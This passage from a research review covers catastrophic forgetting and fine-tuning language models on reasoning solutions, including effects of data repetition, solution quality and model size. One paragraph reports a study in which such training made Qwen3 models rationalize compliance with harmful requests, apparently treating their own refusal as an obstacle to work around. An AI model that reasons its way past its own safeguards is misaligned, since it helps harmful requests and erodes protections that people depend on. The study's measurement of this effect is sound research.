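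More steps alone did not explain the recovery. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes over 2,560 problems with one pass over all 20,480, using the same batch size and 640 steps for each. The repeated data gave higher scores in code (51.7% against 45.4%), science (59.9% against 46.8%) and following instructions (63.4% against 59.8%). Repetition may have a drawback, however, since Sheikh found that a model trained on repeated solutions lost its mathematical ability more easily in later training.

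The content of the solutions mattered too. These are the final scores for Qwen3-14B:

| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Solutions with full reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
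| Full reasoning on an arithmetic game | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The game is the number puzzle Countdown, which teaches almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned general habits such as checking its work and going back after a mistake. The game data still lowered the model's instruction-following score.

Training on the human-written solutions lowered every score in the table, including mathematics. Ren and colleagues attribute this to poor quality, such as missing steps. Unfamiliar wording may also have contributed, since the better solutions came from a model closely related to the one being trained. But similarity within the Qwen family is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same difference appeared in InternLM2.5-20B, an unrelated model. The human solutions cut its code score from 17.6% to 3.9%, while Qwen's solutions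 without reasoning left it at 17.9%.

Stronger base models also improved more. With the same data and settings, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved broadly, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models improved less, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse, even in mathematics. The smallest model kept writing long answers, perhaps because it had copied the style of reasoning without learning to use it.

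However, the same training made all three models tested more likely to comply with harmful requests, though the increase was much smaller when the solutions left out the reasoning. After training with the reasoning, 67.3% of Qwen3-14B's responses to harmful requests showed signs of rationalizing compliance, compared with 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat its own refusal as an obstacle to work around.

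These findings mostly concern what a base model can gain. The same mathematics data might do more harm to a model already trained for dialogue.

### Why studies of model size disagree

Early studies conflicted on whether larger models forget less. Harmon and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, which tested pretrained networks of up to about 100 million parameters and found that the larger ones forgot less. The 2023 study by Luo and colleagues mentioned earlier tested larger language models and found that forgetting increased with size.

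Recent results are still mixed on whether larger models forget less. *CapTrack* found no consistent effect of size between 4 and 80 billion parameters, and larger differences between model families. Size did not reduce forgetting in the chemistry experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues either. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), however, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot much less than one with 0.5 billion, and Dong and colleagues found that larger models lost less mathematical ability in sequential training.

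Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers express the loss. Harmon and colleagues report it as a share of all questions, but a larger model knows more answers and so has more to lose. Dividing each loss by the estimated share of answers the model knew beforehand makes the advantage of size clearer:

| Training of Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
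| Code pretraining, share of all questions lost | 6.8% | 7.6% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Code pretraining, share of known answers lost | 13% | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| Instruction tuning, share of all questions lost | 8.5% | 8.2% | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| Instruction tuning, share of known answers lost | 17% | 14% | 11% | 9% |

The trend does not hold for every skill. After code pretraining, models of all four sizes failed between 53% and 57% of the written mathematics problems they had solved before. They also solved some they had previously failed, so many of the newly failed problems were probably hard ones that a model solves only some of the time. Smaller models also guess more often, so too small a correction for guessing would exaggerate their forgetting.

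Forgetting also depends on how well each model learns the new task. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) reports that forgetting increases linearly as the loss on the new data falls. Models with more trainable parameters forgot more, mainly because they fitted the new data better. The experiments varied the number of trainable parameters through the LoRA rank, so they don't show whether a larger base model forgets more.

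*Forgetting in Language Models* isolates the effect of size by comparing models that began with the same pretraining loss and reached the same loss on the new data. The larger models forgot less. Longer pretraining made a model of fixed size forget more, because it left less spare capacity. A model with 6 million parameters, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could learn more Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English if training also penalised changes in its predictions on text it had generated itself.

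This could explain why larger models forget less in some model families but not in others. If a developer trains every model in a family on the same amount of text, the smallest gets the most text per parameter and has the least spare capacity to learn anything new. If the developer gives larger models proportionally more text, the smallest model no longer has this disadvantage. In these experiments, which used models much smaller than released ones, replay reduced forgetting far more than increasing model size did.
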